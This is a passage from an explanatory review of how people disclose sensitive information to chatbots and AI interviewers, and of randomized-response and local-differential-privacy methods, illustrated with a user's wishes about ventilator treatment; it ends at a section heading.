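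A setting can affect people's sense of privacy even when it includes no promise about privacy. In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) used websites that looked very different to ask people the same questions about bad behaviour. One was amateurish and titled "How BAD Are U???", and the other looked like an official university survey. People admitted more on the amateurish site, although it was no safer. In a further experiment, prompting participants to think about privacy beforehand reduced the effect of such cues. This suggests that the casual design worked partly by keeping people from thinking about privacy.

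When a survey researcher protects the answers, a relaxed design may just remove an unnecessary fear, but it is harder to justify when the risk is real. A chat window with a friendly greeting looks more like the joke website than the official survey, even if the company stores every message. A user who confides in it because it feels informal answers truthfully but misjudges who could learn the answer.

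An assistant's promises therefore have to be accurate as well as brief. Saying "your privacy matters to us" doesn't help the user in the example, who is worried about relatives rather than hackers or advertisers. It would be more useful to tell the user whether someone who picks up the family tablet can open the conversation.

### Believing that no human is listening

A conversational program asks questions and responds to the answers, as an interviewer does, but like a form, it may have no person at the other end. *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) tested whether this matters. Participants in a health-screening interview spoke to a virtual human, an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers led some to believe that a computer was running it and others that a person was.

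Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and less concern with managing the impression they made. They also showed more intense sadness, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The experiment fits the four-condition theory, which depends on such beliefs. But the researchers did not check the answers against medical records, so the results show that people were more open, not that their answers were more accurate. The 2014 technology was also far more limited than current language models, which can hold long conversations on almost any subject.

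People don't always judge correctly whether they are talking to a machine. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, participants rated how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine-based agent. The average was 5.92 among those who used a chatbot, 5.12 among those who communicated with a person through a computer, and 3.10 among those who met a person face to face. A text window can apparently make a human seem like a machine, so studies that compare the two in identical windows need to tell people which one they are talking to.

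### What people tell AI interviewers

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to conduct interviews that would be too expensive with human staff. Most of this work examines whether the models ask sensible questions and collect useful material. Few studies measure whether people are more candid with a model than with a human interviewer.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human interviewers in *Can AI interview?*. They randomly assigned university students to one or the other, told them which it was, and used the same chat window and interview guide for both. The interviews were about seeking academic help, including a time when the student had needed help but hadn't asked for it, which some students might find mildly embarrassing. They analyzed 41 interviews.

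The students could press a button to skip a question. Five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer used it, for a total of 22 skips, but none of the 21 with a human interviewer did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may be less awkward, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that they may have grown tired of its follow-up questions. The AI asked an average of 31 questions per interview, compared with 14 for the human interviewers.

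The first explanation would be good for assistants, since a skipped question is easier to notice than an invented answer. But five people are too few to tell which explanation is right. The difference in skipping was also not one of the study's main comparisons, and its p-value of 0.021 is not corrected for the number of tests the researchers ran.

The evidence that people answer an AI more frankly is weaker. In *MimiTalk*, Liu and Yu (2025) had ten researchers take part in both human and AI interviews that followed the same outline. They report that the AI interviews drew out more candid views on academic integrity, while the human interviews better captured emotional nuance and cultural context. With only ten people and no random assignment to an interviewer, the difference could easily reflect who took part or what they had already said in the other interview.

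Job applicants have an obvious reason to flatter themselves. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025) compared personality scores that a chatbot inferred from conversation with scores from traditional tests. The study matched similar people statistically instead of assigning them at random. The chatbot's scores were less susceptible to social desirability bias but did not significantly predict real-world outcomes, which is a reason not to assume that less flattering answers are more accurate.

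People tell chatbots very sensitive things. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined conversations with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. But these users chose to confide in a chatbot, and nobody knows what they would have told a friend or a doctor, so the figures don't show that using a chatbot made them more honest.

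An earlier laboratory experiment with human and AI interviewers might have provided a better comparison, but student monitors oversaw the sessions, according to *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026). Their presence limited what the experiment could show about whether chatbots reduce social desirability bias.

### How comfortable people say they are

There is more evidence on how people feel about AI interviewers, and most of it is favourable. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) used AI to interview 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election. The voters seemed comfortable discussing their political views, and some preferred the AI because they considered it non-judgmental.

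*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Of 66 people who completed an AI interview, 90.9% felt comfortable. But when asked to compare it with a human interviewer, 19.7% leaned towards the AI, 37.9% leaned towards the human, and the rest chose the midpoint. The interviews were about restructuring code and using AI in project management, so they reveal little about comfort with embarrassing subjects.

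Such figures also leave out many people who disliked the idea. Leybzon and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that makes AI interviewers, had their system telephone 104 members of a US survey panel. Of the 70 who answered, 29 hung up during the introduction, when the system identified itself as an AI. Some may have been busy or uninterested, but those who objected to talking to a machine probably hung up too. In follow-up calls, most of the people reached said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer. A human made those calls, which may have discouraged some from saying they preferred the machine.

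Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, ran a larger study on migration policy, a contentious subject in Germany. They randomly assigned 1,039 people to a spoken interview, a typed interview or a choice between the two, and analysed 571 after dropouts and failures to match records. Respondents rated the AI as polite, clear and impartial, but many, especially those who had typed, said they would prefer a standard survey next time. The random assignment shows how speech and typing compare, but the study can't show whether people were franker with the AI than they would have been with a human, because nobody had a human interviewer.

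Stated comfort is only indirect evidence of honesty. People may feel comfortable with an AI interviewer because they can tell it the truth, or because they find it easy to avoid the subject. Someone who is uncomfortable may still answer truthfully. A study could separate these possibilities only by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI interviewer, asking about something sensitive, and comparing their answers with known facts.

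### Less pressure can mean shallower answers

The social pressure that leads people to hide things also leads them to explain themselves. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice-based AI interviewed 15 university students about their use of AI tools, and a researcher then asked them about the experience. Five said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was observing or evaluating them. But some also put less effort into their answers. One said they "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into all of them.

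The AI received shallower answers than the researcher, but they were about the same length. The median was 18.4 words with the AI and 18.6 with the researcher, although the two conversations covered different subjects. The AI's questioning may have been part of the problem. Only 4.9% of its turns asked for an example or more detail. It also often asked several questions at once, despite an instruction not to, and people tended to answer only the first. A better interviewer might have gotten fuller answers without adding social pressure.

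Two studies that seem to contradict this compared an AI with a text box, which asks no follow-up questions. In Geiecke and Jaravel's study, people interviewed by an AI about what gives life meaning wrote 142% more words than people who filled in open text boxes. Barari and colleagues ran a randomized web survey experiment with 1,800 people and found that a chatbot's follow-up questions produced more detailed and informative answers, but made the experience slightly worse for respondents. Guven and colleagues compared an AI with a person. Their students wrote an average of 112 characters per answer to the AI and 150 to the human, though the difference was not statistically significant. An AI may therefore get more from people than a form does, but not necessarily as much per question as an attentive human.

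A short answer from the end-of-life user could be truthful and still cause harm. The user may find it easy to type "no ventilator" to a machine. A nurse might notice some hesitation and learn that the user would accept a ventilator for two days after an operation. An assistant that only thanks the user and moves on would leave that exception out of the document.

Asking more follow-up questions is a limited remedy. In Wuttke and colleagues' typed interviews, answers kept getting shorter after about the tenth exchange. Follow-up questions may also influence respondents' opinions, according to Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*. One or two questions about exceptions would probably be more useful than a long interview about the user's values.

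### Does a human-like manner bring the embarrassment back?

Developers often make assistants warm and talkative so that people will enjoy using them. If people are more open with a machine because it isn't a person, a more human manner could undo some of the benefit. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues that found some evidence of this. More conversational chatbots drew more self-disclosure but also slightly more social desirability bias, so people may have said more about themselves while presenting it more favourably.

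Tirumala and colleagues cite research by Lilley and colleagues suggesting that changing an AI's synthetic voice could affect answers much as changing the human interviewer does. If so, users who hear a voice that suggests a particular age, sex or region might guess what a person like that would want to hear, just as respondents did with interviewers in the 1940s.

Other evidence also suggests that people remain polite to machines. Leybzon and colleagues gave some respondents 123 questions and others 46. The two groups gave similar ratings when the AI asked for one at the end of the call, but when a human called several days later, a far higher proportion of the short-survey group described the experience as positive. The long-survey group may have hidden their irritation from the AI. However, the later calls also reached people who had quit partway, and the numbers were small.

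A more practical problem is that users may agree with an assistant's interpretation of their answer even when it is wrong. Barari and colleagues' chatbot sometimes assigned an answer to a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. Respondents tended to accept the category, which slightly increased the number of wrong classifications. They may have been polite, or may not have wanted to type a correction. The same tendency would add to the risk, described earlier, that a user asked whether they "want everything done" says yes while wanting the opposite.

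Zhang and colleagues' interviews suggest which human qualities are worth keeping. Participants who liked how the AI listened said it restated their points in different words, but they found repeated remarks such as "wow, that's interesting" hollow. A participant who spoke English as a second language appreciated that it never seemed confused, whereas human listeners sometimes do. But the AI also endorsed opinions. After one student described how companies might use AI in training, it replied that this could speed up learning and improve accuracy, then asked about the disadvantages.

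A friendly manner probably does little harm as long as it doesn't reveal a preferred answer. For example, an assistant can restate what a user has said about ventilators to check that it has understood, but calling the choice "brave" or "understandable" suggests that another choice might be less so. This is an inference from a few small studies. A direct test would keep the questions the same, vary the assistant's warmth and approval separately, and check the answers against information the researchers already have.

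### A harmless listener that keeps a record

Under the four conditions from the first section, an assistant can be safe to tell even if the answer doesn't stay private. Most users probably don't expect it to be hurt, to gossip or to think less of them, which may be enough for someone who only worries about embarrassment in front of the person asking. But when a program asks instead of a nurse, the user's family and the company running the program may still learn the answer, and there is still a stored record of it.

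A conventional survey can separate answers from names, and people seem to value this. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, participants were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than information that could identify them. An assistant often has both, because the user has signed in and may have used the same account for email drafts, bills and family matters. Even with the name removed, a relative could recognise the user from a request for help refusing treatment "without my mother finding out".

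The people who set up a conversation may not control the record either. Participants in Gheyi and colleagues' study talked to ChatGPT through their own accounts and sent the researchers only a summary. The researchers could promise to protect that summary, but the platform might have kept the whole conversation or used it for training, depending on its policies and each person's settings. The instructions did not explain this in detail, and 22.7% of participants named privacy as a concern. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot from an outside company could have the same problem.

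A program can also act on the answers it receives. For their interviews on meaning in life, Geiecke and Jaravel set their program to detect answers that might indicate depression, close the chat and show links to mental health resources. This is a reasonable precaution, but an honest answer could end the interview, and people who knew that might have chosen their words more carefully. A stored answer may also reappear in a later conversation while someone else is looking at the screen.

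Some users will wrongly assume that other people can read their answers, and others will forget that their answers are saved. A brief, accurate statement of who can read the answer could help both groups if it comes before a sensitive question. An assistant might say, if it is true, "I'll save this answer in your account, where anyone who can sign in will be able to read it. You can also leave it blank and write it in the document yourself." Some users would then tell the assistant less. That could be the right decision for a user whose relatives share the account, though a survey researcher might count it as a loss.

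## Randomized response and what it can reveal about one person

Telling users who will have access to their answers helps only if they believe it, and the truth will sometimes give them good reason not to answer. With randomized response, chance partly determines what each person says, so nobody who reads an answer, including the person who asked, can be sure what it means. Researchers can still estimate how common a preference is in the whole group, because they know how often chance affects the answers.

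### Warner's spinner

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed the method for personal interviews. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many members of a religious congregation would refuse a ventilator. The interview goes as follows:

1. The researcher hands the member a spinner. It stops at "I would refuse a ventilator" with probability *p*, and at "I would not refuse a ventilator" with probability 1 − *p*.
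2. The member spins it where the researcher can't see.
3. The member says "yes" if the statement is true of them and "no" if it isn't, without revealing which statement came up.

A "yes" can therefore come from someone who would refuse and got the first statement, or from someone who would accept and got the second. If π is the share of members who would refuse,

P(yes) = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

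The researcher chose *p* and can count the yes answers, so π is the only unknown. Writing λ for the observed share of yes answers and solving for π gives the estimate:

π̂ = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

This estimate is correct on average if people follow the instructions, an assumption the next section discusses. It is undefined at *p* = 1/2, because both kinds of people would then say yes half the time and the answers would contain, in Warner's words, "no information at all".

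The estimate is also less precise than one from honest direct answers. The observed share λ has the usual variance for a proportion, P(yes) × (1 − P(yes)) / *n*, where *n* is the number of respondents. Dividing by 2*p* − 1, which is less than 1, magnifies the error. The result splits into two parts:

Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n*(2*p* − 1)²]

The first part is the sampling variance that any honest survey would have, and the second comes from the spinner.

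With *p* = 0.7, π = 0.2 and *n* = 1,000, about 140 of the 200 members who would refuse get the first statement and say yes. About 240 of the 800 who would accept get the second statement and also say yes. That makes 380 yes answers, or 38%, and the estimate is (0.38 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.2, which matches the true proportion. The variance is 0.00016 from sampling plus 0.00131 from the spinner, so the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for honest direct answers. The variance is about nine times as large, so the researcher would need about 9,200 respondents to match a direct survey of 1,000.

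The comparison changes if people lie when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents, the spinner has a smaller total error than direct questioning if more than about 18% of refusers would lie when asked directly, assuming they would all answer honestly with the spinner. This advantage grows with sample size, because a larger sample reduces the spinner's random error but not the bias from lying. In one of Warner's examples, with *p* = 0.6, the spinner's mean squared error was 1.62 times that of direct questioning with 1,000 respondents, but only 0.84 times with 2,000.

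### Unrelated questions, forced answers and the crosswise model

In a later version, the unrelated-question design, the device selects either the sensitive question or a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born between January and March. If a share θ of people would say yes to the harmless question, then P(yes) = *p*π + (1 − *p*)θ. Researchers who know θ can solve for π as before. If they don't know θ, they need a second random group, with a different value of *p*, to estimate θ.

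Forced response replaces the harmless question with an instruction. Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* describes a version in which people roll two dice in private. They must say yes if the total is 2, 3 or 4, say no if it is 11 or 12, and answer truthfully otherwise. Six of the 36 rolls force a yes and three force a no, so people are told to answer truthfully 75% of the time.

Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and van der Heijden (2005), in *How to Improve the Efficiency of Randomised Response Designs*, point out that the dice seem more protective than they are. Six totals call for the truth and five for a forced answer, so the odds look nearly even. The three researchers treat this as an advantage, because it lets a survey make people feel safer without losing much precision. It would be a poor way for an assistant to earn trust because, like the casual website in the previous section, it gets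 people to disclose more by letting them misjudge the risk.

Forced response also requires some people to say yes to something untrue and embarrassing, which they may resist. Yu, Tian and Tang (2008), in *Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic*, introduced the crosswise model, which avoids both the false answer and the spinner. The respondent reads two questions together:

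- Was your mother born between 1 January and 12 September?
- Would you refuse a ventilator?

The respondent then says only whether the two answers are the same (both yes or both no) or different. If births are spread evenly over the year, about 70% of birthdays fall between those dates. "Same" answers make up 38% of the total and come from refusers whose mothers were born in that period (0.7 × 0.2) and accepters whose mothers were not (0.3 × 0.8). Walzenbach and Hinz (2019) note in *Pouring water into wine* that the formula is identical to Warner's, with the mother's birthday replacing the spinner.

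*Asking sensitive questions using the crosswise model* reports what its authors believed to be the first test of the method. They chose it partly to avoid tempting respondents to protect themselves by always saying no, since neither "same" nor "different" is an obviously safe answer. However, *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) cites studies in which respondents felt less protected than they were.

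Using the mother's birthday hides the sensitive answer only from people who don't know the date. A survey researcher rarely knows it, but an assistant with access to the user's calendar might, and the user's relatives do. Anyone who knows the date could work out the sensitive answer from the reply "same". An assistant would need a harmless fact that neither it nor the relatives could look up, and whose rate in the population has been measured.

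Mangat's design, which Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also compare, protects only one of the two answers. People who would refuse a ventilator always say yes, while the others use the spinner, so a "no" proves that the person would accept one. *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that this design is best when only one answer is sensitive. But an assistant often can't tell which answer is sensitive, and if a user wants to hide that they want a ventilator, Mangat's design could expose that completely.

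### What one answer tells an assistant

A survey researcher can ignore what any single answer means, but an assistant can't, because it has to record one user's preference in the document. Suppose the assistant asks the ventilator question through a private spinner with *p* = 0.7, and its only other information is that 20% of similar users would refuse a ventilator.

In the survey of 1,000 people, 380 said yes, and 140 of them would really refuse. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that this user would refuse from 20% to 140/380, or about 37%. Of the 620 who said no, 60 would refuse, so a "no" lowers the probability to about 10%. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

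P(refuse | yes) = *p*π / [*p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)]

Even after a "yes", the user is more likely to want the ventilator than not. If both possible mistakes are equally bad, the assistant should write "accept" whichever answer it gets, and it will be wrong for 20% of users, the same as if it had never asked. The answer would affect the decision only if *p* were above 0.8, because a "yes" would then make refusal more likely than not. The assistant might act on a "yes" at a lower *p* if it considered unwanted ventilation much worse than a wrongly recorded refusal, but it would then write refusals for many people who wanted treatment.

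Making the answer more useful to the assistant also makes it more revealing to everyone else. At *p* = 0.9, a "yes" raises the probability of refusal to 69%. The assistant could then make a reasonable guess, but so could a relative who saw the answer and knew how the spinner worked. Random noise has the same effect on every reader who starts with the same information, whereas encryption or a password can let the assistant read something that the family cannot.

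### Protection and usefulness are the same quantity

QuantEcon's *Expected Utilities of Random Responses*, a lecture on the theory of these surveys, describes how the statisticians Leysieffer and Warner measured the "jeopardy" of an answer in the 1970s. They divided the probability that someone in the sensitive group would give that answer by the probability that someone outside the group would. For a "yes" to the spinner in the example, this is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. They proved that a survey can become more precise only if the jeopardy of at least one answer increases.

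A formula by Anderson, from the same lecture, shows the connection directly. Let P₁ be the probability that a person would refuse after a "yes", and P₀ the probability after a "no". If everyone is truthful, the smallest possible variance for the group estimate is

Var = π²(1 − π)² / [*n* × (P₁ − π) × (π − P₀)]

For a given group and sample size, a designer can change only the two distances in the denominator, which measure how far a "yes" or a "no" moves the probability for one person. In the example, these distances are 16.8 and 10.3 percentage points, which give the same variance as before, 0.00147. If neither answer moved the probability, the user would have perfect protection, but the assistant would learn nothing and the variance would be infinite.

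The distance between P₁ and P₀ may also affect whether people tell the truth. In a model by Ljungqvist that QuantEcon presents, a person who would refuse dislikes others thinking so but also prefers honesty to lying. In the model's simplest form, this person answers truthfully as long as P₁ − P₀ is no larger than the value they place on honesty. If that value were, for illustration, 40 points, they would answer truthfully with the spinner in the example, where the gap is 27 points, but lie with the two-dice method, where the gap is about 55 points in the same population. Few respondents would do this calculation, but the model explains why a more informative design can produce less truthful answers.

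### Local differential privacy

Computer scientists now describe this protection in terms of local differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one noisy answer can reveal about the person who gave it. "Local" means that the noise enters before the answer reaches the company or researcher. Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016), in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy*, give the standard definition. A method has local differential privacy at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two possible truths *x* and *x′* and any set of reported answers *E*,

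P(*E* | *x*) ≤ e^ε × P(*E* | *x′*)

At ε = 0, the probability of each answer is the same whatever the truth is, so an answer reveals nothing. At larger values, an answer can reveal more. For the spinner in the example, the largest ratio is 0.7/0.3, so ε = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Epsilon is the logarithm of Leysieffer and Warner's jeopardy measure for the more revealing answer.

The limit applies to the change in the odds, whatever the reader already believes. A stranger who puts the chance of refusal at 20% moves to 37% after a "yes". A sister who has noticed the user reading about hospice care and starts at 50% moves to 70%. A small epsilon therefore guarantees that this one answer adds little to what readers already knew, but they may still end up with little doubt.

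The table compares several designs for a group in which 20% would refuse a ventilator. It assumes 1,000 respondents who all follow the instructions.

| Design | Chance of refusal after "yes" | Chance after "no" | Standard error for the group (points) | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinner, *p* = 0.6 | 27% | 14% | 7.8 | 0.41 |
| Spinner, *p* = 0.7 | 37% | 10% | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Spinner, *p* = 0.8 | 50% | 6% | 2.5 | 1.39 |
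| Spinner, *p* = 0.9 | 69% | 3% | 1.7 | 2.20 |
| Unrelated question, *p* = 0.7, θ = 0.25 | 72% | 6% | 1.9 | 2.34 |
| Two dice | 58% | 2% | 2.0 | 2.30 |
| Honest direct answer | 100% | 0% | 1.3 | No limit |

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues rank forced response and the unrelated question with a known rate as the most efficient designs, and Warner's as one of the least efficient. But they compare designs with the same *p*, which don't protect respondents equally. An unrelated question with *p* = 0.7 is twice as precise as a spinner with *p* = 0.7, largely because a "yes" to it reveals much more about the respondent. A spinner with the same epsilon as the two dice would have a standard error of 1.7 points, slightly lower than with the dice.

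Kairouz and colleagues proved that no design for yes-or-no questions can beat the spinner at the same epsilon. They argue that any other method with that level of privacy is equivalent to using the spinner and then scrambling its answer further, which can only lose information. A developer therefore can't find another kind of noise that lets the assistant learn more about this user while protecting them equally well.

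Questions with more options are harder still. For *k* options, a common generalisation reports the true one with probability e^ε / (*k* − 1 + e^ε) and each of the others with equal probability. The graded ventilator question from the section on wording had four possible answers, counting "I haven't decided", so at the example's epsilon the method would report the user's real choice only about 44% of the time.

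### Asking again

An assistant could try to reduce the noise by asking repeatedly. If the user spins again each time, every "yes" multiplies the odds of refusal by 0.7/0.3 and every "no" divides them by the same ratio. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. After five "yes" answers in a row, they are 0.25 × 2.33⁵, or about 17 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

Five yes answers in a row would be unusual, since even a user who would refuse has only a 17% chance of giving them. But the noise averages out over repeated spins. After 25 spins, such a user will have said yes about 17 or 18 times, and 17 yes answers to 8 no answers already imply a 99.8% probability that the user would refuse. Privacy losses, measured by epsilon, add up, so five answers at 0.85 each allow a total of about 4.2.

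*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes this problem in a system that Google used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser. In one example, a person answers the same question 100 times using a coin-flipping method that gives the true answer 75% of the time. If 75 of the answers are yes, the chance that the true answer is no is about 1.4 in a trillion trillion.

Rephrasing the question wouldn't prevent this. A user's wishes about ventilators, feeding tubes and resuscitation are probably related, so noisy answers about each would together reveal more about the user's general attitude than any one answer would.

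### Storing the first noisy answer

The usual solution, called memoization, is to add the noise once, save the noisy answer and repeat it whenever the question is asked again. If the user's first spin produced "yes", every later request also produces "yes", and the probability of refusal remains 37%. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) reviews several methods based on memoization.

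The assistant learns nothing by asking again, because it will get the same answer. The spinner produces a misleading answer for 30% of users, and that answer stays on file. A survey that polls the same people every month therefore can't average away the noise. In the example, the part of the error that comes from the spinner would stay the same for as long as people's wishes did.

A saved answer can also be used to track people. A browser that reports the same long string of noisy answers every day is easy to recognise, even without a name attached. Erlingsson and colleagues therefore add noise twice. The browser permanently saves one noisy version of the true answers, then sends a freshly scrambled copy of that version each time. Someone who collects enough copies can reconstruct the saved version, but not the true answers.

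Memoization works less well when the truth changes. Erlingsson and colleagues use the extreme example of someone reporting their age in days. The true answer changes every day, and the answers are so closely related that together they could reveal the person's age. Medical wishes also change, though less predictably. Suppose a user who would refuse a ventilator decides after a good recovery from surgery to accept one, and the app makes and saves a new noisy answer for the new wish. At *p* = 0.7, there is a 42% chance that the new noisy answer matches the old one, so the assistant wouldn't notice the change. If the answer switches, anyone who sees both versions knows that the user changed their mind but can't be certain in which direction.

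### Who holds the spinner

Warner's respondents held the spinner themselves. They could look at it, test it and hide it from the interviewer, so they didn't have to trust the researcher's promise. Respondents lose that advantage when an app generates the random number. Walzenbach and Hinz point out that the researcher behind an online survey could manipulate the numbers or save them with the answers. From a saved number, the researcher can work out which statement the person was answering, and so learn their true answer.

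In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Spinner-based Randomized-Response Differential Privacy Communication* (2023), Ko, Viswanathan and colleagues recorded the position of their on-screen spinner to check whether people used it correctly (13 of 20 did). This was harmless because participants were answering about an imaginary situation involving drugs. But users of such an interface can't tell whether the spinner records its position. Another group of participants only read that the system would add noise automatically. One comment about distrust was "Just being told that it exists doesn't mean it will work." Ko and colleagues suggest letting people flip a real coin instead.

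People seem to value noise they can see. In *Towards Understanding Differential Privacy*, Bullek, Garboski and colleagues (2017) had 228 people answer sensitive questions with three virtual spinners, which called for the truth 40%, 60% or 80% of the time and otherwise forced a yes or a no with equal probability. For a final, highly sensitive question, over three quarters chose the 40% spinner, the most private. That spinner has the same epsilon as the one in the ventilator example, so most participants preferred a level of protection at which an assistant would learn almost nothing useful. The least private spinner was the next most popular. Some who chose it said they disliked lying, and they saw a forced false answer as a lie even though everyone knew the rules.

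Those participants imagined that their answers would appear on Facebook, which may have made them more cautious than someone talking to an assistant. Most users of real systems also never see a spinner. *What Are the Chances?* (2023) notes that many companies and agencies explain epsilon only in technical documents, if at all, and that the values they use vary widely.

Apple's early use of the method shows why the value of epsilon matters. The company hadn't published its settings, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found them by analysing the operating system's code. Each item that a computer submitted had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is within the usual range. But the system allowed a total of 16 across four kinds of data, and this limit reset every day. An epsilon of 16 allows the odds to change by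 a factor of almost nine million, so the epsilon for a single item was a poor guide to the protection over a week. Those settings are from a 2016 operating system and may have changed since.

In a more recent account, Apple describes using noisy answers to improve its AI features. For a tool that draws custom emoji, randomly selected devices whose owners have agreed to share data report whether they have received a particular fragment of a request. A device may send the true answer or a random one, and hundreds of people must use the same term before the company can detect it. Noisy answers can show a developer what many users ask for and can also serve as training data, but they can't reveal what any one user wants.

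Both of these systems add the noise on the user's own device. If a user instead types "I would refuse a ventilator" into a chat and the company's server randomises the answer afterwards, the user has less protection, because the company has already received the true answer. A user could roll dice at home and type only the randomised answer, but the rest of the conversation might still reveal the true one, for example if the user had just asked how to word a refusal.

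## Whether indirect questions get truer answers

The formulas for randomized response assume that people understand the instructions, follow them and, once protected, tell the truth. Survey researchers have tested these assumptions since the 1960s. They have also tested the crosswise model and the list experiment, in which people report only how many items on a list apply to them. These three methods are called indirect questions.

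### Thirty-five years of tests

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined 38 studies conducted between 1965 and 2000. In six of them, the researchers knew each participant's true answer and could count the wrong ones.

| Method | Average share of wrong answers | Groups tested |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 38% | 7 |
| Face-to-face interview | 42% | 5 |
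| Telephone interview | 46% | 1 |
| Written questionnaire | 47% | 1 |
| Computer questionnaire | 62% | 1 |

Randomized response did best on average, but its lead over face-to-face interviews was small. Each of the last three figures comes from a single group, so it depends heavily on who was in it. The computer figure, for example, comes from a study of welfare fraud by van der Heijden and colleagues in which error rates were high for every method, at 81% on a computer, 75% face to face, and 51% and 54% with two kinds of randomized response. Five of the six studies also asked people directly, and randomized response did better than direct questions in three and worse in two.

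Everyone in these six studies had the trait in question, so the researchers could detect false denials but not false confessions. As a result, a person who ignores the instructions and answers at random will count as truthful about half the time, which is better than most people in the welfare study did when asked directly. Random answers alone could have produced error rates close to the 51% and 54% in that study. They can't explain the error rates between 11% and 28% in four of the studies, where most people must have followed the instructions and told the truth.

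The other 32 studies had no records to check against, so Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues relied on the more-is-better assumption. By that standard, randomized response did better on 168 of 226 questions. Four raters scored each question's sensitivity from 0 to 4, and the advantage was generally larger for more sensitive questions. If 10% of people admit something when asked directly, randomized response would on average raise that to about 14% for questions rated 1 and 19% for questions rated 4.

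The results varied more between studies than chance would explain. Topic, study quality and type of randomizing device did not account for the remaining differences. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues concluded that researchers did not yet have enough control over how the method works in practice.

### Misunderstood and disobeyed instructions

Some of this variation probably arises because people don't follow the instructions. Walzenbach and Hinz describe a 1982 experiment in which Edgell and colleagues rigged the randomizing device, so they knew which instruction each person had received. Between 4% and 26% of people disobeyed when instructed to give an embarrassing answer.

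When people refuse to give a forced "yes", the estimate falls, sometimes below zero. In the two-dice method from the previous section, a sixth of respondents should say yes whatever the truth is. If only 10% of them say yes, the formula gives an impossible rate of about −9%. Höglinger and Jann got a slightly negative estimate from forced response when they asked players of a dice game whether they had cheated.

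Walzenbach and Hinz also cite a 2010 experiment on voter turnout by Holbrook and Krosnick, in which randomized response gave less valid estimates than direct questions. Höglinger and Jann reviewed newer online studies and found that, with few exceptions, randomized response either matched direct questions or changed the estimate in the wrong direction.

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) got a result more favourable to indirect questions when they compared survey estimates with the official count from a 2011 Mississippi referendum on abortion. Direct questions understated the vote against the measure, while indirect methods, including randomized response and the list experiment, came closer to the count.

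A correct total doesn't show that individuals answered truthfully. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, demonstrated this by asking about a school qualification and checking the answers against what respondents had said earlier. The crosswise model gave a total close to the true one despite a false positive rate of 7%, because false negatives cancelled out almost all of the false positives.

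### Why random answers pass the more-is-better test

If people answer a crosswise question at random, about half will say "same" and half "different". The formula turns that into an estimated rate of 50%, whatever the true rate is. When only some people answer at random, the estimate falls between 50% and the rate that everyone else reports:

estimate = (1 − *R*) × *r* + *R* × 50%

Here *R* is the share of people who answer at random and *r* is the rate among the rest. Suppose 10% of people have an embarrassing trait, but only 6% admit it when asked directly. If the crosswise model makes nobody more honest (*r* = 6%) and a fifth of people answer at random (*R* = 20%), the estimate will be 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 15%, which passes the more-is-better test.

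Walzenbach and Hinz avoided this problem by asking about something admirable but rare. They asked residents of Konstanz, a German town, whether they had given blood in the past year, and got 1,340 usable answers. If the crosswise model made people more honest, it should produce a lower estimate than a direct question, whereas random answers would raise the estimate. The estimate was 11.1% with a direct question and 18.1% with the crosswise model. Red Cross figures suggest the true rate was 4% at most.

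Walzenbach and Hinz calculated that about 18% of respondents must have answered at random if the figure from direct questioning was correct, and about 30% if the Red Cross figure was. The crosswise estimate was 22% among people who answered online but only 4% among those who used paper. The people who chose paper may have differed in other ways, but the online result is discouraging because an assistant would also use the method on a screen.

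Random answers distort the overall estimate less when opinion is more evenly divided. If 40% of users would refuse a ventilator and a fifth answer at random, the estimate will be 42%. But measured differences between groups will shrink by a fifth, so a developer could get nearly the right total and still underestimate how much religious and non-religious users disagree.

### The dispute over the crosswise model

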